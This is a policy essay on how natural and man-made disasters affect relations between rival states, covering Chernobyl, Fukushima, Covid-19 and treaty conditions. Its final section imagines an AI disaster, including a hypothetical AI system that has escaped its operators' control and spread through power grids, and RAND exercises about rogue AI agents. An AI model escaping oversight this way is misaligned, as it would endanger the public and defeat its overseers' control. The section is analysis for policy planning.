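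But the same conditions are consistent with a rival exploiting the disaster. A government that is fighting rebels and guarding three borders has few troops to spare after an earthquake, which makes it a more tempting target. The rivalry may also cause internal strife, as when one state arms the other's rebels. *External Threats, Political Turnover and Fiscal Capacity* (2020) reports that countries with more interstate disputes between 1946 and 2000 also had more civil wars, and that 62 percent of the countries that had a dispute also had a civil war. A pair of states with severe unrest may therefore be unusually hostile in ways that are hard to measure.

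Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 test with different data, but some related work supports its result. In *Climate bones of contention*, Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell (2021) studied disputes over territory, seas and rivers in Europe and the Americas from 1901 to 2001. Unusual and volatile climate conditions made states more likely to make new claims and to use threats or force over existing ones. This is not independent confirmation, because all three researchers also worked on the 2022 study, and unusual climate conditions are not the same as disasters.

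If states in disaster-prone regions fight more even in years without disasters, as Bas and McLean's findings suggest, then comparing a pair of states that suffers many disasters with a pair that suffers few will overstate the harm that disasters do. Comparing years with and without disasters within the same pair can understate it, for the reason Sawada gives.

### How a waiting-time model works

The 2022 study uses duration models, which are statistical models of how long it takes for something to happen. In this case they concern the wait from one dispute to the next. The basic quantity is the chance that two rivals who have been quiet so far will have a dispute in the coming year. Statisticians call it the hazard rate, but "annual risk" is a clearer name in a field where a hazard is an earthquake. A common form of the model is:

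annual risk = baseline risk × e^(b × D)

D is 1 if there has been a disaster and 0 if there has not, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The researcher estimates b from the data. If b is zero, disasters make no difference, and if b is positive, they raise the risk. When the annual risk stays the same from year to year, the average wait is simply:

average wait in years = 1 ÷ annual risk

In an invented example, the baseline risk is 10 percent a year, so the average wait is 10 years. If b is 0.405, a disaster multiplies the risk by 1.5, to 15 percent, and the average wait falls to 6.7 years.

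That calculation assumes the higher risk lasts until the next dispute, but public anger about a relief effort is unlikely to last six years. If the risk is 15 percent for one year and then returns to 10 percent, the average wait is 1 + 0.85 × 10 = 9.5 years. The 1 is the first year, and 0.85 is the chance that it passes without a dispute, after which the usual 10-year wait applies.

| Annual risk after the disaster (invented) | Average wait if the increase is permanent | Average wait if it lasts one year |
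|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (no change) | 10 years | 10 years |
| 11 percent | 9.1 years | 9.9 years |
| 15 percent | 6.7 years | 9.5 years |
| 20 percent | 5 years | 9 years |

A disaster can double the risk of conflict for a year while shortening the average wait before conflict by only a tenth. The doubled risk matters to diplomats dealing with the aftermath, but the average wait matters more for the long-term course of a rivalry.

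Duration models can also use waits that have not ended. If two rivals had their last dispute in 1995 and none by the end of 2010, researchers know only that the wait for the next one is at least 15 years. The models include such pairs with that minimum, because leaving them out would remove many of the most peaceful ones. To test whether internal strife matters, researchers can let b take one value for pairs with strife and another for pairs without it.

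### Timing and motive

A shorter wait between disputes does not reveal which state started the next one, let alone why. The competing explanations imply different aggressors and different timing:

| Explanation | Who starts the dispute | When |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The stricken state | After people begin to blame the leader |
| Exploitation | Its rival | Before the stricken state recovers |
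| Pre-emption | The state that expects to suffer more | Before a disaster |

Knowing which state struck first helps narrow the possible explanations for a war, but it can still mislead, as in the 1971 war between India and Pakistan. In November 1970 a cyclone killed hundreds of thousands of people in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The government's poor relief effort added to Bengali anger at rule from West Pakistan. Civil war broke out in March 1971, India supported the Bengali rebels, and in December Pakistan bombed Indian airfields.

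These events closely match Nelson's pattern. A stricken state with a mismanaged recovery and a civil war attacked its rival about a year after the disaster. But Pakistan's rulers were trying to hold on to East Pakistan, so it would be odd to describe the air raids as an attempt to distract people from a failed relief effort. Indians and Pakistanis could also disagree about who started the conflict. If India's support for the rebels counts as the first hostile act, the war looks more like India exploiting Pakistan's weakness.

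The statistical studies therefore test whether the timing of disputes fits the diversion account, but not what leaders intended. Cabinet minutes, diaries or instructions to state media would be better evidence of motive. Researchers could also compare disasters of similar size that governments handled well and badly. If leaders are diverting attention, disputes should mainly follow the badly handled disasters. If disputes are just as common after competent relief efforts, weakness or some other cause is more likely. This comparison would still be imperfect, because a government too weak to organize relief may also be too weak to deter an attack.

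Blaming foreigners need not lead to a military dispute. During Covid-19, governments traded accusations without taking military action, and accusations alone may serve a leader just as well at much less risk.

### What small disputes say about war

*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) sets out the Correlates of War project's definitions. The project counts a conflict as an interstate war only when sustained battles between states' armed forces cause at least 1,000 deaths, whereas a militarized dispute may cause none. The standoff over Imia/Kardak and an invasion can therefore each count as the dispute that ends an interval, although an invasion is far more serious.

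*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* treats disputes and wars alike, on the view that states use force of any kind to settle international issues. This is reasonable for studying how often states resort to force, but less suitable for judging whether an earthquake makes war more likely, especially if the extra disputes are gestures for an audience at home.

Disasters could clearly increase disputes between states yet have almost no effect on war if the additional disputes rarely escalated. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 in every 100 ordinary disputes grow into wars. If disasters caused 20 more disputes like these, one more war would follow on average. But if only 1 in 100 of the additional disputes escalated, because the leaders behind them wanted publicity rather than territory, those 20 would lead to an average of 0.2 wars.

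Reviews of the field tend to find that disasters have a weak effect on war. Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019) concludes from earlier research that disasters are unlikely to cause wars between states. Xie and colleagues limited their review to violence within states because the literature finds climate-related conflict between states less likely. The 2022 result concerns a much lower level of force, so it does not contradict either review.

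Small disputes can still do considerable harm. A patrol staged for television can end in a collision, and even one that ends safely gives opponents of better relations a reason to demand that talks stop. A leader who wanted rapprochement would then face a stronger domestic backlash for continuing them.

### Why some rivals still draw closer

An average increase in disputes allows for many exceptions. Consider a hypothetical 100 pairs of rivals, each with a 10 percent chance of a dispute in the coming year, with a disaster striking every pair.

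| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Risk after the disaster | Expected disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders already want a thaw | 10 | 2 percent | 0.2 |
| Serious unrest and several rivals | 30 | 25 percent | 7.5 |
| Neither | 60 | 10 percent | 6.0 |
| All pairs | 100 | 13.7 percent | 13.7 |

Without the disasters, about 10 disputes would be expected. The disasters raise the total by 37 percent, so a researcher would correctly report that they increase conflict. But they also make a dispute far less likely in 10 of the pairs of states and have no effect in most of the rest. Case studies of disaster diplomacy draw heavily on pairs like those 10, which are the ones people remember.

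Outcomes can also differ within a single pair of states, which may clash in the middle of a rapprochement. When the Greek pilot died near Karpathos in 2006, the two foreign ministers kept the thaw going, but a dataset that recorded only the confrontation would show the relationship getting worse.

Turkey in 1999 is a harder case for the diversion account, because the conditions for diversion were largely in place. The state had fought Kurdish militants for years and had come close to war with Syria in 1998, and Turks were furious about the slow official response to the İzmit earthquake. Greece was a ready target, since the Turkish president had accused it of supporting terrorism only months earlier, but the Turkish government accepted Greek help. Turkey had reason to want good relations, because Greece could still block its candidacy for the European Union. This is only one exception to a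 tendency, but it suggests that unrest and a convenient enemy are not enough to make leaders turn anger outward when they have more to gain from the enemy's cooperation.

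## Disasters caused by people and the agreements that follow

Turks could blame their own officials for the death toll of the 1999 earthquake, but they had no reason to blame Greece. After a reactor accident or a laboratory leak, though, another government may be responsible. People abroad may still sympathize with the victims, but they also want to know who was at fault and who will pay. The responsible government has reason to hide what happened, and the investigation can become part of the dispute between rivals.

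Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would lose 10 points through blame and compensation if it admitted an accident at once, and 25 if it hid the accident and others found out. On average, it would lose less by hiding the accident if the chance of discovery were below 40 percent. Radiation detectors in neighbouring countries raise that chance. A treaty that obliges governments to report accidents raises the penalty, because a government that stays silent also breaks a promise. If the penalty rose to 40 points, the government would lose less by hiding the accident only if the chance of discovery were below 25 percent.

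### How Sweden discovered Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes the first report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. In it, the energy ministry claimed that the fire was out, the core was cooling and nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat. The leaders in Moscow soon learned that these claims were false and ordered an evacuation, but they did not warn other countries.

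On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off as staff arrived at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station. Its managers first suspected their own reactor. According to the Kyiv Post, the radioactivity was on the workers' shoes, and the meteorologist Christer Persson traced the wind back to the south-western Soviet Union. A Swedish defence researcher concluded that the material came from a power station. Sweden's embassy asked the Soviet authorities whether there had been an accident, and they denied it. The embassy asked again that afternoon and still got no confirmation.

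That evening the Soviet news agency TASS issued a statement of a few sentences. It was the first time the Soviet Union had acknowledged a nuclear accident (UPI, 1986). TASS followed it with a list of American nuclear accidents, according to The Cipher Brief. The American government had not known about the disaster either. A CIA memo described in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the agency first heard of it from Sweden.

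Soviet secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. An American intelligence memo called the official figure of two deaths "preposterous", although two people had died on the first day. The concealment continued inside the Soviet Union for years. On 8 May the health ministry secretly raised the population's permitted radiation dose tenfold, and many patients then left hospital.

### Accusations and proposals in the same month

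Western governments offered both sympathy and criticism. In early May the leaders of seven industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, offered aid, asked what had caused the explosion and called for better rules on sharing information. In a memo, Jack Matlock, a White House adviser on Soviet affairs, called the Soviet response a "PR fiasco". He warned that exploiting it too openly might corner the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but thought the United States could still benefit indirectly. The European Community banned fresh food from the Soviet bloc, and Poland complained that this would cost it at least $35 million.

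Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the Chernobyl accident on 14 May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* reports that he accused Western media of a "fountain of lies" and denied that Moscow had withheld information. The White House replied the same day, calling his charges unfounded and blaming any inaccurate reports on Soviet secrecy (Reagan Library, 1986).

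Yet the American and Soviet governments wanted much the same remedy. *Chernobyl' Update* (1986), an American embassy cable held by the Reagan Library, lists four concrete proposals in Gorbachev's speech, one of which included a system for notifying other countries of reactor accidents. The White House said that his ideas on reactor safety deserved serious consideration, and an American draft reply noted that they closely resembled the proposals from Tokyo. The quarrel over blame did not prevent an agreement, because each government could want warning of future accidents without accepting the other's account of what happened in April.

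### What the two conventions require

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body to which both superpowers belonged, organised the negotiations. On 21 May its board called for two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted them between 21 July and 15 August and approved the texts by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Iran and Iraq, then at war with each other, both took part, as did North and South Korea. The IAEA's member states adopted the treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

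The drafters could draw on earlier agreements and guidelines. The Nordic countries had signed an agreement on emergency assistance in 1963, and the IAEA had circulated model agreements in 1967 (IAEA Bulletin, 1986). In June 1982, a group of experts recommended further work, which led to the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) and a companion set on assistance. These guidelines were voluntary, but Chernobyl persuaded governments to turn existing advice into law.

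The first treaty, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), covers accidents that could send a significant amount of radiation into another country. It applies to any nuclear reactor and to other listed activities, such as storing nuclear waste. The responsible state must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and any country that may be affected, giving the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps, and keep this information up to date. Each state must also have a contact point available at all hours.

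The treaty has no inspectors and no penalties, and the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether a release is significant. States may opt out of binding arbitration. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, though Szasz (1986), in *International Atomic Energy Agency*, records that all five nuclear powers said they would voluntarily apply the convention to all their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

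The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, lets a state ask any other party or the IAEA for help, wherever the accident happened. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it need not help. Parties must also tell the agency which experts and equipment they could offer. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory, while the helpers supervise their own staff. India and Pakistan had no such rule for relief in 2005, when they argued over who should fly Indian helicopters.

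### A false account of the cause

From 25 to 29 August, a delegation of Soviet scientists led by the chemist Valery Legasov explained the accident to foreign experts at the IAEA in Vienna. The delegation mainly blamed the operators, and an IAEA advisory group based its first report on this account. But on 3 July, Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, had told the Politburo that the operators had broken rules and that reactors of this type were also "potentially dangerous" by design.

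In Chernobyl's type of reactor, the nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. The control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction, could briefly strengthen it as they went in. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at the plant who led a later Soviet inquiry, told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button because their test was over, and that power then rose almost a thousandfold. The IAEA's advisers used the inquiry's findings to correct their report in the early 1990s.

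Steinberg can only guess why the delegation misled the meeting, but he suspects that the ministry responsible for the reactors wanted to protect the industry's reputation. The Western nuclear industry also had a reason to believe the Soviet account, because people living near Western reactors had less to fear if reckless operators had caused the accident.

The false Soviet account of the Chernobyl explosion did not delay the conventions, because negotiators had finished drafting them ten days before the meeting at which it was presented. They needed to know where the radiation had come from, which Sweden had established within a day of the alarms at Forsmark, but not why the reactor had exploded. A treaty on reactor design would have required knowing the cause, and the Soviet account would have led negotiators to focus on training operators instead of replacing control rods.

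Soviet cooperation was still a great change. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, told a visiting British minister that November that Moscow would not have cooperated even three years earlier (Henderson, 1986, *Mr Renton's Call on Dr Hans Blix*). Blix also thought that an early visit by IAEA officials had helped the Soviet government reassure its people. Openness therefore benefited the Soviet leaders too, once they could no longer hide the accident.

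### Whether Chernobyl changed Soviet arms control policy

Soviet policy on nuclear weapons had begun to change before the accident. The Soviet Union stopped testing them on 6 August 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* notes. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* traces that plan to the spring of 1985, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few experts on the Soviet General Staff began secretly drafting it.

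In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Vladislav Zubok nevertheless gives the Chernobyl accident an important role. He writes that Gorbachev was torn that spring between wanting to abolish nuclear weapons and fearing the missile defences that President Ronald Reagan planned to put in space. In Zubok's account, Chernobyl "forced his hand". It made disarmament seem a moral duty, and Gorbachev used it to discredit the heroic image of the Soviet nuclear programme. Later that year, at talks in Stockholm, Soviet negotiators accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces, the first in the history of arms control. Before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October, Gorbachev also stopped insisting that British and French weapons be counted in the nuclear balance.

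Gorbachev wrote 20 years later that Chernobyl "opened my eyes like nothing else". In the same article, reposted as *From the Archives- Chernobyl, not Peristroika, Caused Soviet Union Collapse*, he denied that the cost of the clean-up had forced him to end the arms race, and pointed to his January proposal, which predated the accident. Notes from a Politburo session soon after the accident, which are better evidence than his memory, record him saying that one or two more such accidents would be worse than a total nuclear war.

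But Gorbachev also had a tactical reason to make the comparison. In his speech of 14 May he extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing and invited Reagan to meet him in Hiroshima to discuss a test ban. A Western diplomat in Moscow called this a "rather naked attempt" at propaganda, and Washington still refused to stop its own tests. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev explained the origin of the Reykjavik meeting differently. In his account, summarised in the Hoover Press's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*, Gorbachev had the idea on holiday in August out of frustration with the slow talks in Geneva.

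Chernobyl did not start Soviet disarmament, which was already under way. The accident probably sped it up by giving Gorbachev, who already wanted deep cuts, a vivid argument against officials who did not. How much it contributed is hard to say, since Zubok considers Gorbachev's domestic reform programme a decisive reason for disarming. The strongest evidence of the accident's influence would be a concession that Gorbachev had refused before it and then justified by it. The inspections agreed at Stockholm come closest, but their timing alone does not establish that the accident led to them.

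Chernobyl had a better chance of helping diplomacy than the disasters that failed to bring Iran or Cuba closer to the United States, because a radioactive cloud was directly relevant to negotiations about nuclear weapons. The earthquake in Bam, for example, had nothing to do with sanctions. In 1987 the two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* traces the treaty to Reykjavik and to Gorbachev's January proposal.

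### Why Three Mile Island and Fukushima brought no comparable treaties

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. About 140,000 people left their homes, but very little radiation escaped and no other country was harmed. Foreign governments asked for information and reviewed their own reactors. The main failures were in American training and regulation, which the United States could correct without a treaty. American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and in 1982 the IAEA began to offer safety reviews to countries that asked for them.

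These reforms mattered more after Chernobyl, when nuclear operators around the world copied the American institute in founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. Even if it leads to no treaty, an accident may therefore produce methods that diplomats and engineers can use after the next accident.

In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems of the Fukushima nuclear power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA's members responded with an action plan that was not legally binding. Much of the radiation drifted over the Pacific, and the conventions of 1986 already covered warnings and assistance. The remaining, harder question was whether to make countries rebuild unsafe plants. Switzerland proposed a binding rule, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled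 for a declaration.

Fukushima also affected relations between China and Japan. China sent a rescue team in 2011, and its premier visited the region that May, but this goodwill did not prevent a serious confrontation over disputed islands in September 2012. The disaster later gave China a new way to put pressure on Japan. In August 2023, Japan began releasing treated water from the plant into the sea. The IAEA had judged that the effect would be negligible, but China banned all Japanese seafood. It agreed to resume imports from most of Japan in June 2025, then stopped them again that November during a quarrel over Taiwan.

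### Agreements after the Cuban Missile Crisis

Rivals sometimes make safety agreements after narrowly avoiding a disaster. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. During the crisis, messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow.

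That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating since 1958 but could not agree on how many inspections were needed to detect secret underground tests, so the treaty left those tests out. The crisis seems to have made the leaders more willing to accept a partial ban, but like the earthquakes of 1999, it did not start the talks.

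The United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals for another 25 years. They supported opposite sides in Vietnam, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000 by 1986. The hotline was useful because the rivalry continued. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the two governments used it to explain their naval movements to each other.

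A safety agreement should therefore be judged by a different standard from a reconciliation. The hotline succeeded if it made an accidental war less likely, even though each side still aimed missiles at the other. Iran and Iraq both helped to draft the conventions of 1986, but this brought them no closer to peace, and they fought for two more years. Such an agreement can still help later diplomacy if it shows officials that the other side keeps its word on small matters.

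### Covid-19 between the United States and China

The first exchanges between the United States and China over Covid-19 resembled those after an earthquake. On 24 January 2020, President Trump publicly praised China's efforts and transparency. Two weeks later, the State Department said it had helped deliver nearly 18 tons of donated medical supplies to China. In April, when New York was short of ventilators, Chinese donors sent it 1,000 with Beijing's help.

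By then the two governments were blaming each other. Police in Wuhan, where doctors identified the first cases, had reprimanded a doctor for warning his colleagues. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to the city, and Trump began to call it the "Chinese virus". In April he suspended American funding for the World Health Organization (WHO), which he accused of helping China hide the outbreak. Both governments faced criticism at home for their handling of the epidemic, so each had a reason to blame the other.

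The search for the virus's origin became part of the quarrel. A team of international experts visited Wuhan in early 2021 but had trouble getting raw data on the first patients. Its joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", while the head of the WHO said the possibility needed more investigation. American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves about the origin. In 2025 a WHO advisory group found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but it could not exclude a leak because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

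The source of the virus was much harder to establish than the source of the Chernobyl fallout. Persson could trace a radioactive cloud back along the wind, but tracing a virus requires early samples and records, which the suspected state controls. Refusing to share them may suggest guilt, but an innocent government might also refuse if it expects its rival to twist the findings. The demand for compensation gave China another reason for caution. In March 2025 an American judge ordered China to pay the state of Missouri about $24 billion for hoarding protective equipment, a ruling that Beijing does not recognise.

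Scientists cooperated far better than governments during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 11 January 2020 a team led by the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the virus's genome through an Australian colleague, and American researchers began designing a vaccine within days. Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after publication. Like the hurricane experts of Cuba and the United States, these researchers did valuable work together without improving relations between their governments.

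The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China also rose, from 60 percent in 2019 to 73 percent in July 2020. But it had already risen from 47 percent in 2018, during the trade war, so some of the later increase might have happened without Covid-19.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, the WHO's members decided to negotiate a treaty on pandemics, and in May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement. It commits them to improve prevention and monitoring and to share medical technology on terms that both sides accept. Its most contested part responds to the Covid-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine. States would quickly share samples and genetic data on dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that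 as a donation.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement gives the organization no power to order lockdowns or vaccination, and no means of punishing a state that hides an outbreak. Members left the rules for sharing pathogens to a separate annex, with a target date of May 2026. States can sign the agreement only after the WHO's assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 states ratify it.

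China supported the agreement. The United States had withdrawn from the negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026, so the treaty does not bind the two rivals to each other. In 1986, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union both joined in drafting the nuclear conventions within three months of the accident.

### Kingdon's account of policy change

The American political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some crises change policy and others do not. He studied how issues reach the agenda of the United States government and described three "streams" that usually develop separately:

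- **Problems:** officials come to see a condition as something they must deal with, often because of a disaster or alarming figures.
- **Policies:** specialists work out proposals and make them practical, sometimes for years before anyone in power takes an interest.
- **Politics:** the public mood, elections and pressure from organised groups make leaders more or less willing to act.

When Kingdon's three streams of problems, policies and politics come together, they open a "policy window", which may soon close. What he calls policy entrepreneurs use the window to attach a proposal they already favour to the new problem. Blix did something like this in 1986, when the IAEA had voluntary guidelines ready and Gorbachev wanted to appear open.

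Kingdon wrote about one government, but a treaty requires two or more to be willing at the same time. If the politics are independently favourable 30 percent of the time in each of two rival states, they will be favourable in both only 9 percent of the time. A shared disaster can draw both governments' attention to the same problem at once, but it does not necessarily make both willing to act, and a quarrel over blame may make one or both less willing.

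### Five proposed conditions for an agreement

Writers on AI governance have used several of these cases to ask when a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future danger plain while there is still time to act on it, leads to an international agreement. They propose five conditions:

- An existing institution has the expertise and standing to bring governments together.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
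- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political interests favour cooperation.
- A workable solution is available.

One case is the damage that industrial chemicals called CFCs did to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974 and reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. By then the United Nations' environmental agency was working on the problem, and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals.

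The table applies the five conditions to these cases and to the missile crisis. Several of the entries are debatable.

| Case | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Interests aligned | Solution available | Binding result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, 1962 | Not needed | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Hotline and test ban |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason to act | Partly | None |
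| Ozone hole, 1985 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Montreal Protocol |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Source only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Limited | No | Partly in force already | None |
| Covid-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, without the United States |

A clear cause does not reliably indicate whether a disaster will lead to an agreement. The causes of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima were fairly clear, and neither accident led to a treaty. Governments adopted the conventions that followed Chernobyl while the Soviet account of the accident was still false. Scientists suspected that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but they did not announce strong evidence until two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Governments apparently need to know only enough to agree on a remedy, and they could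 agree on early warnings after Chernobyl because they knew where the radiation had come from.

The condition about political interests has a different weakness, because it is hard to separate from the result. Anyone who knows that governments signed a treaty will naturally conclude that their interests favoured one. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would have to judge those interests from statements and negotiating positions from before the agreement.

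Testing the five conditions also requires a case that was not used to derive them. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Moscow at first denied responsibility and secretly kept the flight recorders for nearly a decade. Relations with Washington were at their worst in years. Yet in May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, including both superpowers, adopted a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific.

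Four of the conditions fit that case reasonably well, since an institution existed, the attacker was known, the victims came from several countries and the remedies were simple. General political alignment was missing, but the two governments needed only a shared interest in preventing another such incident, a much lower standard that bitter rivals can meet.

Explanations fitted to known outcomes can look convincing by chance. Suppose a researcher wants to explain which of six disasters led to an agreement. An irrelevant condition that is present or absent with equal probability in each case has a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six outcomes. If the researcher considers 40 such conditions, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about 47 percent.

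The choice of cases is also biased, because people remember disasters that led to famous treaties. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government hid the accident for decades, and no international agreement followed. A fair test would list all large accidents that could have affected other countries and record the five conditions for each before looking at which agreements governments signed.

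## Whether an AI disaster would work differently

No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of the İzmit earthquake or Chernobyl, so nobody has seen how rival states behave after one. Any answer has to be inferred from earlier disasters, by asking which of their features helped or harmed relations and whether an AI disaster would share them. An AI disaster here means severe but recoverable harm in which AI played a material part. This excludes minor harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, and catastrophes that leave no governments to negotiate.

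Consider an invented power failure. Electricity goes off across much of the United States, China and several other countries, and engineers need a week to restore it. The cause differs in three versions of the story:

- **Runaway system:** an AI system has escaped its operators' control and spread through the computers that run the grids, threatening both rivals.
- **AI-assisted attack:** a militant group has attacked the grids with the help of an AI model that a Chinese company released for anyone to download.
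- **Unknown cause:** investigators never establish what happened.

On the first day, all three versions look the same to the people in charge. Hospitals are running on generators, telephones are failing, and ministers have to address the public.

### How quickly people suspected AI in November 2026

A run of technology failures in November 2026 was a mild preview of such a day. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a worldwide Microsoft outage on 11 November and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that grounded American flights for more than four hours on 13 November. Payment delays at JPMorgan Chase followed on 16 November, and outages at Apple and the National Security Agency on 17 November. The companies and the government said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by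 a cyberattack. Microsoft said AI had played no part in its outage.

Many people suspected AI before any of these explanations appeared. *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages* (Sabin, 2026) reports that when the FAA grounded flights, people quickly blamed an AI tool the agency was introducing. Speculative posts about the Microsoft outage nearly tripled on its second day, and by then almost one post in five offered an alternative explanation. *Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on the evening of 16 November the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that he believed "it's the SI", meaning superintelligence, based on an industry contact he would not name. In the same interview Mullin called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98 percent certain they were not a cyberattack.

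AI had an indirect role in at least one failure. The director of national intelligence blamed the NSA outage on software patches that followed an alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find those flaws. So even an official who knew all the facts would have struggled to say briefly and honestly whether AI was responsible.

Some people blamed foreign enemies instead. A fabricated statement attributed to the head of JPMorgan Chase encouraged speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers. Suspected bots wrote about 30 percent of the posts promoting conspiracy theories. During one outage, they wrote 34 percent of the conspiratorial posts but also 27 percent of the rest, so they probably amplified suspicion more than they created it.

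*The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing* (Tangermann, 2026) also describes panic buying and rumours of a coming blackout. The pressure to name a culprit would be far greater during a real blackout that was killing people. The November outages show how fast suspicion forms, but because they were short and the American government accused no foreign state, they show little about how rivals would act on that suspicion.

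### Proving the cause

After an AI disaster, unlike after an earthquake, governments would want to know whether AI was involved, whose system it was and whether anybody intended the harm. Much of the evidence would be in the records of private developers and power companies. A developer might have deleted its records or want to hide them, and attackers can divide their work among several models and accounts so that no single record shows the plan.

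Even an honest developer might not be able to explain what its system did. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this point by comparing AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to particular wires and a leaking coolant line. AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

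Rivals are more likely to become hostile when the cause of a disaster is in doubt, as they did over the origin of Covid-19. Chernobyl is a more encouraging case, because governments agreed on two conventions before they had a true account of why the reactor exploded.

Rivals might therefore cooperate without understanding why an AI system ran out of control, provided each was convinced that the other had not sent it. If the system left the same traces on the American and Chinese power grids, comparing them could help show that neither country had sent it. But each government would have to show the other what it had found on its own grid.

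### Accidents that look like attacks

A government whose grid has failed may quickly suspect an enemy, because hostile states do attack power networks. Hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours in 2015.

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this problem in four exercises in 2025, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe. Fifty people in all played senior American officials during a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the country. What they wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

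- If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. In the second half of each exercise, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. By then a real government might already have moved its fleet. The exercises are evidence of how Americans see their options, but only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and nobody played the Chinese side.

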